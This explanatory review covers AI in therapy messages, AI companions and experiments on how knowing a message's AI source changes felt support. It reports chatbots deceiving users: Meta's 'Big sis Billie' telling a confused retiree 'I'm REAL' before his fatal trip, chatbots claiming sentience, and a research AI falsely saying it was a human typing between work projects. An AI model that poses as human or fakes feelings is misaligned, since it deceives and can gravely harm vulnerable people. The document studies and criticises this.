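The American Psychological Association's 2025 guidance on AI asks psychologists to explain the purpose, benefits and risks of AI tools to clients and to obtain informed consent. The American Counseling Association's code of ethics dates from 2014, before ChatGPT, but it lets clients choose whether to use technology in counseling. Therapists need more specific guidance to apply these standards to a particular email or recording. Lloyd (2026) reports in *As AI Moves Into Therapy, Social Workers are Racing to Set Limits* that most American social workers in a recent national survey wanted clearer ethical guidelines, stronger client protections and more training.

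The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Best Practices for the Use of Artificial Intelligence by Mental Health Therapists* (2025) is much more detailed. The Kansas board that licenses counselors and social workers hosts it on its website. The guidance sets different standards for different uses. Therapists who want to record or transcribe sessions should get the patient's consent and make sure the patient knows they can refuse. Quinn's therapist did not meet this standard. If AI writes text for the patient's records or recommends treatment, the therapist should disclose it. A patient who objects cannot insist on treatment without the tool, but the therapist should try to find them another therapist.

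The standard for messages is less strict. Therapists should disclose that AI contributed to a message, but they may do so at the beginning, in a note at the end or in an email signature. Hope would have learned the truth from a note at the end, but only after she had taken comfort from the message, much as the Vanderbilt students reached the line about ChatGPT last. If the disclosure is in a signature that appears under every email, the client cannot tell which ones the therapist wrote alone.

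*Ethical Decision-Making Guidelines for Mental Health Clinicians* proposes a stricter rule, which no professional body has issued. Clinicians would have to tell clients whenever they use AI in treatment, name the type of tool, explain how it handles data and let clients opt out. Declan's therapist would clearly have broken this rule. The rule is less clear about a short message between sessions, which the therapist might not regard as treatment.

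Under the Utah guidance, patients can withdraw consent at any time, and the therapist must then stop promptly. The therapist should also warn them that the AI company may keep and use data it has already received. Quinn's therapist could offer to stop recording, but that alone would not have removed the earlier session from the company's servers.

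## What happens when an online companion turns out to be an AI?

Declan, Hope and Clarke all had real therapists, whom they could confront about using AI. Someone who discovers that an online friend or lover was an AI cannot do the same, because the person they thought they knew never existed, though a company or a criminal may be responsible for the messages.

Users of companion apps normally know from the start that the character is an AI, so they don't discover it later. They can become attached to it anyway. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 users of AI companions. In a second study, 110 of them chatted with a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. From the third week, their perceptions of this chatbot began to resemble their perceptions of their own companions. Hwang and colleagues relate such bonds to parasocial relationships, the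 one-sided attachments that audiences form with television personalities, but point out that an AI can talk back.

A companion-app user may still come to think that a human is typing, or believe a character that claims to be a person or to have feelings, and only later learn the truth. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, collected the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots and had a language model classify the 391,562 messages. The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages. These claims were much more common in longer conversations, as were declarations of romantic interest. The 19 were not typical users, since many came from a support group for people with such experiences, and the percentage doesn't show how often they believed the claims. But a user who did believe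 them could be hurt to learn the truth, even if the app had always described its character as an AI.

### "Big sis Billie"

In one case, a man believed that a chatbot was human although its maker had labeled it as an AI. Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef in New Jersey, had had a stroke some years earlier and had recently begun to suffer bouts of confusion. On Facebook Messenger he exchanged romantic messages with "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona created by Meta. The Reuters article *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025) describes how he set off one evening in March 2025 to visit Billie at an address the chatbot had given him. He fell near a parking lot on his way to the train and died three days later.

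A notice that AI generated the messages appeared at the top of the chat, but the chatbot's first few texts pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" remained in small type under Billie's name. A blue check mark, which Meta uses to show that a profile is authentic, appeared next to the profile picture. Bue repeatedly asked for assurance that Billie was real, and the chatbot answered "I'm REAL".

Bue apparently never learned that Billie was an AI. His family found the messages on his phone the day after his fall, while he was on life support. His wife, Linda, asked who Billie was, and their daughter Julie replied, "Mom, it's an AI." Julie recognized this at once from the same chat her father had read, which suggests that a label that is clear to one reader can fail to inform another.

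Julie told Reuters that if the chatbot hadn't claimed to be real, her father would probably not have believed that someone was waiting for him in New York. That is plausible, though his confusion makes it hard to be sure. He had asked the same kind of direct question that got Avery the truth from her boyfriend. Horwitz found no rule in Meta's internal standards against chatbots telling users they were real people. Meta declined to explain why it allowed this. Four months after Bue's death, its personas were still telling a Reuters reporter they were real.

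### Ashley Madison's fake profiles

Some dating sites used automated personas long before language models could hold a conversation. One was Ashley Madison, a site for people seeking affairs. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices deceptive business practices, sued its operators in December 2016. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2016) alleges that the site had 28,417 "engager profiles" in 2014, all but three of them female, which staff had made from the photographs and details of members inactive for at least a year. The profiles sent "winks", stock messages and automated replies to members who had no credits, and many of those members paid for full membership to write back.

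Gizmodo's *Ashley Madison Code Shows More Women, and More Bots* found crude opening lines for the bots, such as "u busy?" and "anybody home? lol", in the site's leaked code. It counted 70,572 bot accounts in the leaked database, well above the FTC's figure, perhaps because the two counts cover different periods. About 20 million of the 31 million men in the database had received mail from a bot. Many presumably ignored it, so the number who believed they had met someone is probably lower.

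Members learned about the bots when hackers published the company's internal data in the summer of 2015. Kushner (2016), in *Scammers and Spammers*, interviewed one member, Christopher Russell, a Maryland bar owner who had joined while going through a divorce. Russell paid $100 for credits to answer the women who had shown interest in him, but they didn't reply. He assumed they had lost interest, and after a few months he stopped logging in. After the leak, he joined a class action. He wanted his $100 back and objected to sites taking money "when nobody is on the other end of it".

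Russell's reported complaint is about fraud rather than heartbreak, as he had never become close to anyone on the site. The news may have made the earlier silence less hurtful, since at least some of the women who ignored him were not real women.

The company could claim to have disclosed the practice, because its terms of service had for years mentioned profiles that simulated communication with real members. Few people read such terms closely, and those who did still couldn't tell which profiles were fake. The company shut down the fake profiles in the United States, Canada and Australia in 2014. But according to Fortune (2016), an Ernst & Young report that the company commissioned found that some American users exchanged messages with foreign bots until late 2015.

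The operators agreed to pay $1.6 million to settle the federal and state cases (FTC, 2016). Only one of the complaint's five counts concerned the fake profiles. The others dealt with data security and the site's failure to delete personal information, so the sum is a poor measure of the harm the bots caused.

### A week with two partners

Bue died without learning that Billie was an AI, and Russell had formed no attachment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) addresses the question more directly. It reports an experiment in which people spent a week getting to know an AI partner they believed was human and then learned the truth. The researchers were studying romance-baiting, a fraud in which criminals build emotional closeness over weeks or months and then steer the victim into a fake investment. They wanted to know whether an AI could build the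 victim's trust.

The researchers recruited volunteers from a university community and its networks, and told them the study was about how people form relationships online. Unlike the Reddit users in the University of Zurich's experiment, these participants knew they were in a study and had agreed to take part, but they did not know that one partner would be an AI. Thirty-two people enrolled. Ten withdrew, which the researchers attributed to a lack of time or interest, leaving 14 women and 8 men from 12 countries.

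Each participant texted two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a university staff member with six hours of training, and the other was an AI. Both followed a plan that the researchers had based on scammers' methods, but kept the conversation platonic. On the last day, both asked the participant to install a harmless app.

Participants then rated their trust in each partner. The AI scored higher overall (p = 0.007), on emotional trust (p = 0.004) and on felt connection (p = 0.020). It also scored higher on reliability and on trust in online communication, but those differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.076 and p = 0.085). Participants sent the AI 70 to 80% of their messages. One called it "a very good listener", and another found its company "almost addictive".

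The AI also persuaded more people to try an app, 46% compared with 18%. In a group of 22, that is about ten people compared with four, so the percentages make the gap look more precise than it is. The two partners recommended different apps and gave different reasons, which may have affected the result.

Some participants in the study became fond of the AI within a week, so they had something to lose when they learned the truth. The study does not show that people generally trust an AI more than a person. The human partners were chatting as part of their jobs and may have been less attentive than a friend would be, and the ten people who left may have enjoyed the chats less than those who stayed.

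### The debriefing

Gressel and colleagues told participants about the AI in two steps. After participants had completed the trust ratings, the researchers informed them in a message that the study concerned romance-baiting scams and that "One of your conversation partners was an AI designed to build trust." They added that the ethics board had approved the deception, that it was necessary for the study, and that participants could contact them with questions or concerns. They did not yet say which partner was the AI.

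Participants then said how much they agreed that they were surprised, and that knowing about the AI would have changed their responses. They also guessed which partner was the AI and explained why. In a second message, they learned the AI partner's name, for example "Jairam", and that the other partner belonged to the research team. They then answered more questions, including whether they had been convinced the AI was human and what they had liked most and least about talking to it.

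The paper's appendix prints the questions about surprise and changed responses, but the paper does not report the answers. Participants also didn't rate their trust again after the reveal, so the study shows how much they trusted the AI while they thought it was human, but not how much of that trust remained.

The fullest reaction in the paper comes from an anonymous participant whose comment ends, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real." The participant had really enjoyed the conversations but briefly suspected AI because the replies were so nice and caring. When the participant asked about it, the partner said he was typing between work projects. The participant believed him and came to picture a developer who worked from home, got bored, and missed his parents and favorite food.

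The participant was shocked, and perhaps somewhat sad, but also said plainly that the conversations had been enjoyable. This is only one comment, and the researchers chose to quote it, so we shouldn't generalize from it. They report that nobody showed distress during the study, but they don't describe contacting participants again, so they may have missed regret that set in a few days later.

The second message may also have left participants with a misleading contrast between the AI and their other partner, whom it identified only as a member of the research team. That partner was a real person, but had also been following a plan for building trust. A participant who took comfort in thinking that at least one of the week's friendships had been genuine might have felt differently on learning this.

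### Recognizing the AI in hindsight

When participants guessed which of their two partners had been the AI, 20 of 22 were right, compared with about 11 expected by chance. Yet during the week, nearly all of those who voiced doubts had concluded that the partner was human. They accepted simple excuses even when the AI forgot a participant's name or introduced itself a second time.

Gressel and colleagues think the most likely explanation is hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as obvious after learning it. On this view, participants reinterpreted oddities they had explained away. The researchers compare them to scam victims, who often recognize the warning signs only after someone has exposed the fraud.

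But the question had also become much easier. During the week, a suspicious participant had to decide whether a friendly stranger might be a machine. Afterwards, participants knew that exactly one of the two strangers was a machine, so they only had to compare them. Many people could answer correctly even if they remembered the week accurately.

Asking participants about their suspicions before revealing anything could separate the two explanations. In *Who are you?* (2026), an AI imitates a particular person in a group chat. Researchers interview the participants, ask whether they suspected an AI, and only then tell them that one player was an AI. Gressel and colleagues first asked their participants directly about AI after the debriefing had revealed that one was involved.

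Someone who learns that a companion was an AI may then find the clues obvious and feel foolish for having missed them, and a friend who hears the story may agree. Whichever explanation is right, the 20 correct answers are a poor reason to call anyone foolish, because nearly everyone had missed the same clues a few days earlier.

### Grief, shame and a changed past

Learning that an online companion was an AI changes the meaning of what people gave as well as what they received. Avery could reread her boyfriend's apology in a minute, but a companionship of several months may include thousands of messages, many of them written by the recipient. On the fourth day of Gressel and colleagues' study, the AI partner pretended to be ill, and a published excerpt shows a participant responding with sympathy. After the debriefing, that participant would have had to accept that there had been no sick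 friend to comfort.

No interview study appears to have followed people after they learned that a long-term online partner was an AI. Gressel and colleagues describe their week-long study as the first of a relationship that long with an AI whose identity was hidden. They kept it to a week partly to limit emotional attachment. The closest evidence on longer relationships comes from romance fraud by human criminals, and applying it to AI partners is an inference.

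*The Online dating romance scam* (Whitty and Buchanan, 2015) reports interviews with 20 people, aged 38 to 71, whom criminals had deceived with invented identities. The false relationships had lasted from a couple of months to three years. Sixteen people had lost between £300 and £240,000. Most found the loss of the relationship devastating, including people who had lost no money, and many described it as a death. Two said they would have paid to keep the relationship going even though they knew it was false. A man called Paul said he "kind of missed the person that has been created", although he knew by then that he had probably been writing to another man.

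Paul grieved for a character, and his grief doesn't obviously depend on a human having played the part. People who lose an AI partner in this way might well feel the same. They might also find the loss hard to explain, since nobody has died and the comfort they received did help at the time. Many of Whitty and Buchanan's participants had found the relationship therapeutic and felt able to tell the partner everything about themselves, so they lost a confidant just when they had something very painful to confide.

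Shame made this worse. Participants reported that family and friends thought them stupid or were angry about the money, and many told no one the whole story. Only one had a supportive family, which helped her recover. Another had broken with a close friend who warned her about the scam, and was then too ashamed to admit the friend was right. Most participants felt depressed, and a few had considered suicide.

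Part of this distress comes from the crime rather than the lost relationship. *Mental health and psychosocial sequelae of fraud victimization*, a systematic review, finds distress, depression, anxiety, shame and loss of trust among victims of many kinds of fraud, including identity theft, which involves no romance. A person whose AI partner never took any money might avoid some of that distress. They could still feel ashamed of having been fooled, which doesn't require a financial loss. The four people who had lost nothing to the scammers also felt victimized.

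The comparison is also weaker because there may be nobody behind an AI partner, whereas a scammer's invented identity hides a criminal who read the victim's messages and exploited them. *Romance Scams*, which summarizes earlier interviews, reports that most victims struggled to separate the criminal from the fake identity even after someone had told them the truth. People who learn that their partner was an AI may not have to make that separation. Some might be relieved that nobody was laughing at them, though others might find it worse that nobody had been listening.

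The relationship also does not have to end. A romance fraud is over once the victim understands it and stops paying, whereas a chatbot like Billie will usually keep answering. Whitty and Buchanan regard clinging to the invented partner as an ineffective way for victims to cope, because it leaves them open to a second fraud. Someone who keeps talking to an AI partner after learning what it is may also be in denial, or may have become an ordinary companion-app user. Without interviews, it is hard to say which is more common.

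Some victims of romance fraud have probably been reading AI-drafted messages without knowing it. Between late 2024 and 2025, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 34 people from inside scam operations, and all reported daily use of ChatGPT. Workers used it to translate and polish messages and to draft replies based on the victim's words. The researchers had not heard of any operation that had automated the whole fraud. A victim who learns that the partner was invented may therefore still not know which messages a person wrote.

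## How does knowing the source change the way support feels?

The volunteers who texted an AI partner for a week trusted it more than their human partner, but they thought both were people. If they had known from the start which one was the AI, they might have valued its messages less, even if the messages were just as attentive. To find out how much less, researchers have to separate the effect of the words from the effect of what the recipient believes about their source.

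### The reply and its label

A two-by-two design separates the effect of a reply's text from the effect of what people believe about its source. Some participants receive a reply written by an AI, and others receive one written by a person. Within each group, the researchers tell about half the participants that an AI wrote the reply and the rest that a person did, so two of the four resulting groups hold a false belief about the source. The effect of the text is the difference between AI and human replies, averaged across the labels. The effect of the belief is the difference between AI and human labels, averaged across the replies.

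Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, used this design with people dealing with complex situations in their own lives. Participants recorded a description of their situation, and either another recruit or Microsoft's Bing Chat wrote a reply of similar length. When the participants came back later to read the reply, the researchers told them that either a person or Bing Chat had written it. Participants rated how much the reply made them feel understood, validated, affirmed, seen, accepted and cared for. The researchers averaged these six ratings to measure how "heard" participants felt.

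The Korean statistics class page *실험 & 통계 분석 실습* reruns the analysis on the study's public data from 455 participants. It gives these averages on a scale from 1 to 7. Each participant counts toward one label average and one source average.

| Measure | AI label | Human label | AI reply | Human reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling heard | 5.13 | 5.81 | 5.74 | 5.17 |
| Accuracy of the reply | 5.44 | 5.75 | 5.92 | 5.24 |
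| Responder understood me | 5.09 | 5.80 | 5.79 | 5.07 |
| Connection to the responder | 3.94 | 4.88 | 4.71 | 4.07 |

Participants felt 0.57 points more heard by AI replies, but 0.68 points less heard when they saw the AI label. Researchers often compare such differences across studies with Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the spread of individual ratings. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, so the label's effect was medium (d = 0.49).

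Labeling a reply as AI lowered its rating by almost exactly the same amount whether an AI or a human had written it. Correctly labeled AI replies were rated higher for their text but lower for their label, and they scored about a tenth of a point below correctly labeled human replies, a difference that was not statistically significant (d = −0.08, p = 0.56).

This near-tie depends on who wrote the human replies, which came from online recruits rather than friends or trained counselors. The labeled AI might have done worse against better human helpers, or beaten the recruits if the model had been better. Each group also had only a little over 110 people, so the data are compatible with a modest advantage for either side. The AI's replies may have done well because they kept to emotional support. In a follow-up study, outside raters found that the AI avoided the excessive practical suggestions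 that people tended to offer.

The label affected some of the four ratings more than others, lowering connection by 0.93 points but accuracy by only 0.32. Participants who thought Bing Chat had replied still mostly agreed that the reply had captured what they said, but they felt much less connected to its author.

### Understanding, shared feeling and care

In nine studies with 6,282 participants, Rubin and colleagues found that people rated AI-generated replies as less empathic when they believed that an AI, rather than a person, had written them. The result held for short and long replies and across different waiting times and language models.

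The effect was smaller than in Yin and colleagues' experiment. For the first study, Zhao reports d = 0.34 for overall empathy and d = 0.43 for a measure of mutual warmth, energy and trust. In Zhao's own replication, with 272 participants and a newer model, the effect on empathy was d = 0.47. Participants in both groups rated the reply highly, with an average of 9.15 out of 10 under the human label and 8.46 under the AI label. Better models have apparently not removed the label's effect. But we can't tell from the two empathy figures whether the effect has grown, because Zhao's participants were considerably older than Rubin and colleagues'.

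Rubin and colleagues also asked which parts of empathy the label affects. They prompted the AI to write replies that emphasized understanding the person's feelings, sharing those feelings, or caring about the person's well-being. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, the label made almost no difference to how empathic replies seemed when they emphasized understanding. Replies that emphasized shared feeling or care seemed more empathic when participants thought a person had written them. Zhao's replication found a similar pattern, although the difference for understanding narrowly missed significance (p = 0.078) and might have reached it in a larger sample.

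It is reasonable for recipients to react this way. A reply that correctly identifies why someone is upset is equally correct whoever wrote it. But "My heart aches for you" is a statement about the writer's feelings, and a reader who learns that a language model wrote it has good reason to doubt it.

Rubin and colleagues offered people an immediate response from an AI or a delayed one from a human, and many chose to wait. Some waited even when the human would only read about their experience and not reply. Better writing from an AI would not give these participants what they wanted, which was for a person to know what had happened to them.

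### Suspecting that an AI helped

Some of Rubin and colleagues' participants who were told that a human wrote the reply suspected that an AI had helped, although the researchers had not suggested it. The more AI help they suspected, the less empathy and support they perceived.

These suspicions weren't randomly assigned, so they may be partly a result of the low ratings rather than their cause. Someone who finds a reply cold may conclude that a machine helped write it, as Ella did with her friend's condolences. Zhao's smaller study found no significant relationship between suspected AI help and lower ratings for responses labeled as human. Zhao suggests that the sample may have been too small, or that people now accept AI help more readily as long as the response still comes from a human.

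There is randomized evidence about openly stated AI help, but it comes from medical advice. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, 1,050 people rated advice labeled as coming from a human, an AI, or both together. Compared with the human label, the combined label lowered perceived empathy about as much as the AI label did (d = 0.26 and 0.27). The combined label also lowered perceived reliability.

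If comfort worked the same way, a friend who admitted to some help from ChatGPT would seem no warmer than one who let it write everything. But Avery said she would have minded less if her boyfriend had started from his own thoughts. Readers in the medical study may have given the human no credit because they couldn't tell from the label "human and AI" who had supplied the thoughts.

Suspicion also weakens the case for hiding an AI's involvement. In the experiments, an AI reply does better when it is labeled as human, but an actual recipient may suspect AI from the style and lose some of that benefit without being told. People who write their own messages can also lose the benefit of being seen as human, like the counselors on the Indian helpline whose clients took them for machines. The psychologist Anat Perry, one of Rubin's co-authors, warns in the Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy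 Still Matters in the Age of AI* that "perceived sincerity" may begin to disappear as people assume every message is AI-generated.

### Closeness in a longer exchange

Participants in Yin and colleagues' study read only one reply, which left little time for a relationship to form. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) studied 492 university students in Germany during a 15-minute exchange. It used a text version of the Fast Friends Procedure, in which two strangers answer the same questions and read each other's answers. Some pairs made small talk, while others had a "deep talk" on subjects such as their most treasured memory or what they value most in a friend.

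The students thought the exchange was live, but the answers already existed. Three women and three men had written the human answers in a laboratory. Google's PaLM 2 model had written the AI answers in February 2024, in the roles of six fictional students. The researchers added short delays so that the partner seemed to be typing.

Afterwards, participants chose one of nine pictures of two overlapping circles to show how close they felt to their partner. When all of them believed their partner was human, those in the deep-talk group felt closer to the AI (4.48) than to the real students (3.85, p = 0.028). The spread of the ratings implies an effect size (d) of about 0.36. In small talk, the human partners scored somewhat higher, but the difference was not significant.

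The AI's answers contained more words about the self, emotions and relationships than the human answers, and participants felt closer to partners who disclosed more. Kleinert and colleagues suggest that people hold back because others might react badly or misuse what they reveal, a risk an AI doesn't face. The AI's "memories" were invented, and a participant who felt closer because of them might be especially upset to find this out later.

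A second comparison, with 334 participants, added groups who believed they were talking to an AI. Average closeness was 4.17 with the human label and 3.72 with the AI label (p = 0.028), which implies a d of about 0.25. Closeness still rose by about 1.0 point during the exchange when participants thought their partner was an AI, compared with 1.2 under the human label. The difference between these rises slightly understates the label's effect, because participants who expected an AI also started out feeling a little less close.

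The paper's title says the AI outperformed humans "only when labelled as human". The reported averages do imply that AI and human answers scored almost the same, about 3.7, when labeled as AI. But the test of whether the label changed the AI's advantage was not significant (p = 0.155), so "only" is too strong. Correctly labeled AI answers scored close to correctly labeled human answers, as in Yin and colleagues' experiment.

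Participants who thought they were talking to an AI also wrote less, about 182 words compared with 198. The partner's answers were fixed, so writing less could not change the replies they received. In a live conversation, someone who writes less gives the AI less to respond to, and the support may get worse. A person who believes an AI is human may confide more, and cannot take back what they shared once they learn the truth.

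The study has other limits. The participants were students without mental health problems, and each partner's answers were the same for everyone, so the AI never responded to what a participant had just said. A current model in a live chat could do much better than PaLM 2 did in 2024. Kleinert and colleagues emailed participants the truth two weeks after data collection ended, nearly four months after the earliest conversations, but the paper reports no ratings collected after that email.

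### Benefits when people know it is an AI

Several studies have found that people can benefit from support they believe comes from an AI. Ho, Hancock and Miner (2018) had 98 people talk to an online partner whom they believed to be either a chatbot or a person. *Replika in the Metaverse* reports that those who disclosed to a chatbot gained as many emotional, relational and psychological benefits as those who disclosed to a person. People benefited more from talking about feelings than about facts. Some of the relief may come from putting a feeling into words, which a person can do whoever is listening.

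The sample was small, however. If the 98 people split evenly, the experiment would more often than not have missed an effect as large as the one in Rubin and colleagues' first study. It is good evidence that people can benefit from talking to what they think is a chatbot, but it only weakly supports the claim that the label makes no difference.

Believing the listener is an AI can even help. *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026) reports six studies with 3,341 American adults about minor troubles such as a rude remark or a social slight. In the first three, participants were less afraid of being judged when an AI supported them, and they reported better well-being as a result. In the other three, participants had expected little empathy from the AI, so it exceeded their expectations more than human helpers did, and they judged its support more effective.

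Raveendhran and Foulk caution that their results may not apply to serious distress or long-term support, and that they measured everything immediately afterwards. The advantage may also shrink as people come to expect more from AI. Still, hiding the AI has a drawback that can easily go undetected in ratings of warmth, because recipients who mistakenly think a person is reading may feel embarrassed for no reason.

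Outside raters may also prefer openly labeled AI replies. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) asked 556 people to compare replies to other people's experiences. The raters found the AI's replies more compassionate even when they were told who had written each one, and even when the human writers were trained crisis-line volunteers. But these raters were judging how well the replies comforted strangers, and did not themselves need a person to care about them.

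### Preferring a human and rating the AI higher

People can choose human support more often and still rate AI support higher. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let participants choose repeatedly between a reply from a human and one from an AI, and always told them the true source. In the first three studies, participants imagined themselves in situations such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died. They chose the human 57% to 62% of the time but rated the AI's replies higher, by 0.89 points on a seven-point scale in the first study.

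The AI's advantage fell to about 0.2 points when the researchers used human replies chosen for their quality, which supports the suspicion that ordinary recruits are easy to outperform. Participants in a fourth study, who received replies about their own lives, also tended to prefer humans but rate the AI higher.

Participants also thought the AI had put more effort into its replies than the humans had. Morris and his colleagues at Koko had argued that an algorithm's empathy might lack value because it takes no effort, so this result is surprising. Readers seem to infer effort partly from the text, even when they know a machine produced it.

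But Wenger and colleagues' participants rated AI replies only after choosing AI, so the ratings may reflect getting what they wanted. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of talking to an AI from the effect of getting the partner one wanted. Participants recalled a significant emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or another participant. The researchers then assigned them a partner at random, told them which it was, and had them chat for five minutes. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other, and 944 people remained in the combined analysis.

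Participants who had chosen the AI and were paired with it rated the conversation as clearly more empathic and enjoyable than participants with human partners did. Those who had wanted a human but got the AI gave about the same ratings as participants with human partners, though they were somewhat more satisfied. When a language model scored the AI's messages for empathy, the scores did not differ between the two AI groups. So the difference seems to come from how participants perceived the messages rather than from what the AI wrote.

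Most people in these experiments chose the AI, unlike Wenger and colleagues' participants. Choosing the human meant talking with a stranger, so fear of judgment may have mattered more. People who say they prefer a human may be thinking of a friend or a therapist, which none of these studies could provide.

After only a brief conversation, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI over a human stranger for a future emotional experience, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. In a separate 28-day study with OpenAI, personal conversations also shifted people's preferences from humans toward AI. All the participants knew they were talking to an AI, so up-front disclosure does not prevent this shift.

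### What up-front disclosure costs

In the label experiments on emotional support, people rated replies lower when told they came from an AI. The effect was small to medium, with d mostly between 0.25 and 0.5. Koko's users reacted similarly in 2018 when the bot presented a peer's reply as its own. But recipients still felt heard, grew closer to their partner during a conversation and sometimes worried less about being judged. So if a service tells people up front that their partner is an AI, this seems to make the support feel somewhat less warm but keep much of the benefit. It also lets people who want a human look for one, and people who choose the AI may get more from it.

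People gave these ratings within minutes of an exchange. The ratings cannot show whether a labeled reply comforts someone less by the next day, or whether the initial disappointment fades as the person gets used to the AI.

Learning that an AI drafted a message could take away more comfort when the message comes from someone the recipient knows. Apart from coworkers in some of Raveendhran and Foulk's simulations, the humans who replied in these experiments were strangers. Avery wanted an apology from her boyfriend in particular. A label saying that ChatGPT wrote it would have taken away evidence that he was sorry, and if she had seen the label first, she would have lost that evidence before the apology could comfort her.

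## What is lost when the source is revealed afterwards?

Avery had already taken comfort in her boyfriend's apology when she learned that ChatGPT had written it. Dorigoni and Giardino's reveal experiment is the closest direct test of what is lost in such a discovery. Participants rated Roberta's card to Anna before and after learning who had written it.

### Roberta's card

The card contained "a warm thought" for Anna and a wish that she would find strength in the people who care for her, and it ended "With love". After the first rating, 40 people learned that ChatGPT had written it, 40 that the florist had, and 40 that Roberta had. The table gives the average ratings before and after they learned this, on scales from 1 to 5.

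| Who wrote the card | Authenticity | Respect | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.78 → 2.08 (−1.70) | 4.42 → 3.40 (−1.02) | 2.55 → 2.30 (−0.25) |
| The florist | 3.80 → 2.15 (−1.65) | 4.35 → 3.60 (−0.75) | 2.68 → 2.65 (−0.03) |
| Roberta | 3.83 → 4.35 (+0.52) | 4.42 → 4.22 (−0.20) | 2.50 → 2.98 (+0.48) |

The card's authenticity fell by 1.70 points when ChatGPT had written it and by 1.65 when the florist had, so the loss was about 97% as large with a human ghostwriter. Participants seem to have minded that Roberta hadn't written the card herself, and hardly cared whether the ghostwriter was a person or a machine.

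AI may matter somewhat more for respect than for authenticity. The gap in respect between ChatGPT and the florist was 0.27 points, about a quarter of the total loss. Neither gap was statistically significant, but with only 40 people per group, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference. Based on the reported statistics, the 95% confidence interval for the authenticity gap is roughly −0.6 to 0.7 points, so the true penalty could be noticeably larger for AI or for the florist.

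In their abstract, Dorigoni and Giardino emphasize that attribution to ChatGPT led to the "steepest declines in authenticity and moral respect". This is correct for the averages but leaves out that the florist's card did almost as badly. They also propose an "authenticity valley", in which a message that seems sincere loses its value once its source turns out to be non-human or distant from the recipient. They explain this partly by people's tendency to see human qualities in machines, but that cannot explain the florist result, because the florist is human.

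Participants who learned that Roberta had written the card raised their authenticity ratings by half a point, although most had presumably assumed this already. Compared with this group, the loss grows to 2.22 points for ChatGPT and 2.17 for the florist, but the gap between those two stays the same.

The experiment is a limited guide to Avery's situation, partly because the card was meant for someone else and nobody asked the participants again later. None of them reported a strong personal connection to AI software, so people who use it more enthusiastically might react less strongly. The paper's discussion also says handwritten notes did better than typed ones, but its methods section describes only a printed note, which is a reason to rely more on the reported ratings than on the discussion.

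A second, exploratory study is best set aside as a comparison with up-front disclosure until someone explains its figures. It told 40 people the possible sources from the outset, but its average authenticity ratings for the friend (3.78) and AI (2.08) are identical to the first study's ratings before and after the ChatGPT reveal, and so are the standard deviations. The match would be a remarkable coincidence in a separate sample and may be a copying error.

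### Practical advice may lose less

Most of a sympathy card's value depends on who sent it, because the card contains little information, but advice can be useful whoever wrote it. In *Revealing the source*, Jain, Pareek and Carlbring (2024) had 140 people rate answers to ten personal problems, such as a lack of motivation. The participants believed human counselors had written all the answers, but ChatGPT had written half. Six months later, 111 of them rated the same answers again, this time knowing the source of each.

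ChatGPT's ratings for authenticity, professionalism and practicality barely changed after the reveal. Ratings of the human answers rose on all three (d = 0.42 to 0.57), which put them ahead on authenticity. Here the reveal seems to have helped the human writers without hurting ChatGPT, much as Roberta gained when participants learned that the words were hers.

That is encouraging for people who received practical help. But no comparison group rated the answers a second time without learning the sources. If ratings would have risen anyway over six months, for instance because people had become used to ChatGPT, Jain and colleagues could have missed a real loss. Also, the participants rated answers to other people's problems, and many had a background in psychology.

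### A message as evidence about the sender

One explanation for the loss in the card experiment is that people read a kind message as evidence that the sender is kind. Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, tested this with a fictional friend, John. Participants imagined that other people had harshly criticized a plan they and John had worked on for a neighborhood fair. In one version, the criticized suggestions were John's, and he sent a text apologizing. In the other, the suggestions were the participant's, and John sent a text blaming the participant. Some participants also saw the label "parts of this message were written with the help of AI".

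In the first study, 119 participants rated from 1 to 9 how likely a warm person would be to communicate like this, and how likely a cold person would be. The researchers divided the "warm" rating by the sum of the two. Ratings of 6 for a warm person and 2 for a cold one give a score of 6 / (6 + 2) = 0.75, which makes the message fairly good evidence of warmth. A score of 0.5 means the message doesn't help to tell warm people from cold ones.

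The apology scored 0.75 without the label and 0.50 with it. The blame scored 0.39 without the label, which points toward coldness, and 0.50 with it, though this second change was not significant on its own. On average, the label made both messages uninformative about John.

In a second study, 280 people rated John's warmth on a seven-point scale. The label lowered his rating from 5.83 to 4.75 when he apologized and from 5.59 to 4.76 when he thanked the participant. It made no significant difference when he bragged or blamed. If people simply disliked those who use AI, the label should have lowered these ratings too. When asked why John had used AI, participants most often said that he needed help finding the words. Only 9 of the 145 reasons the researchers counted concerned disregard for the recipient.

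This account also fits the result for the florist, whose words give Anna no evidence of how Roberta feels. It suggests that Avery's discovery removed a reason to think her boyfriend was sorry, but didn't prove that he wasn't. She was left believing, as she had before the apology, that he had dismissed her. But Khadpe and colleagues showed the label with the message, so applying their result to late disclosure is an inference. Someone who learns the source later may already have drawn a conclusion from the message and find it harder to give up.

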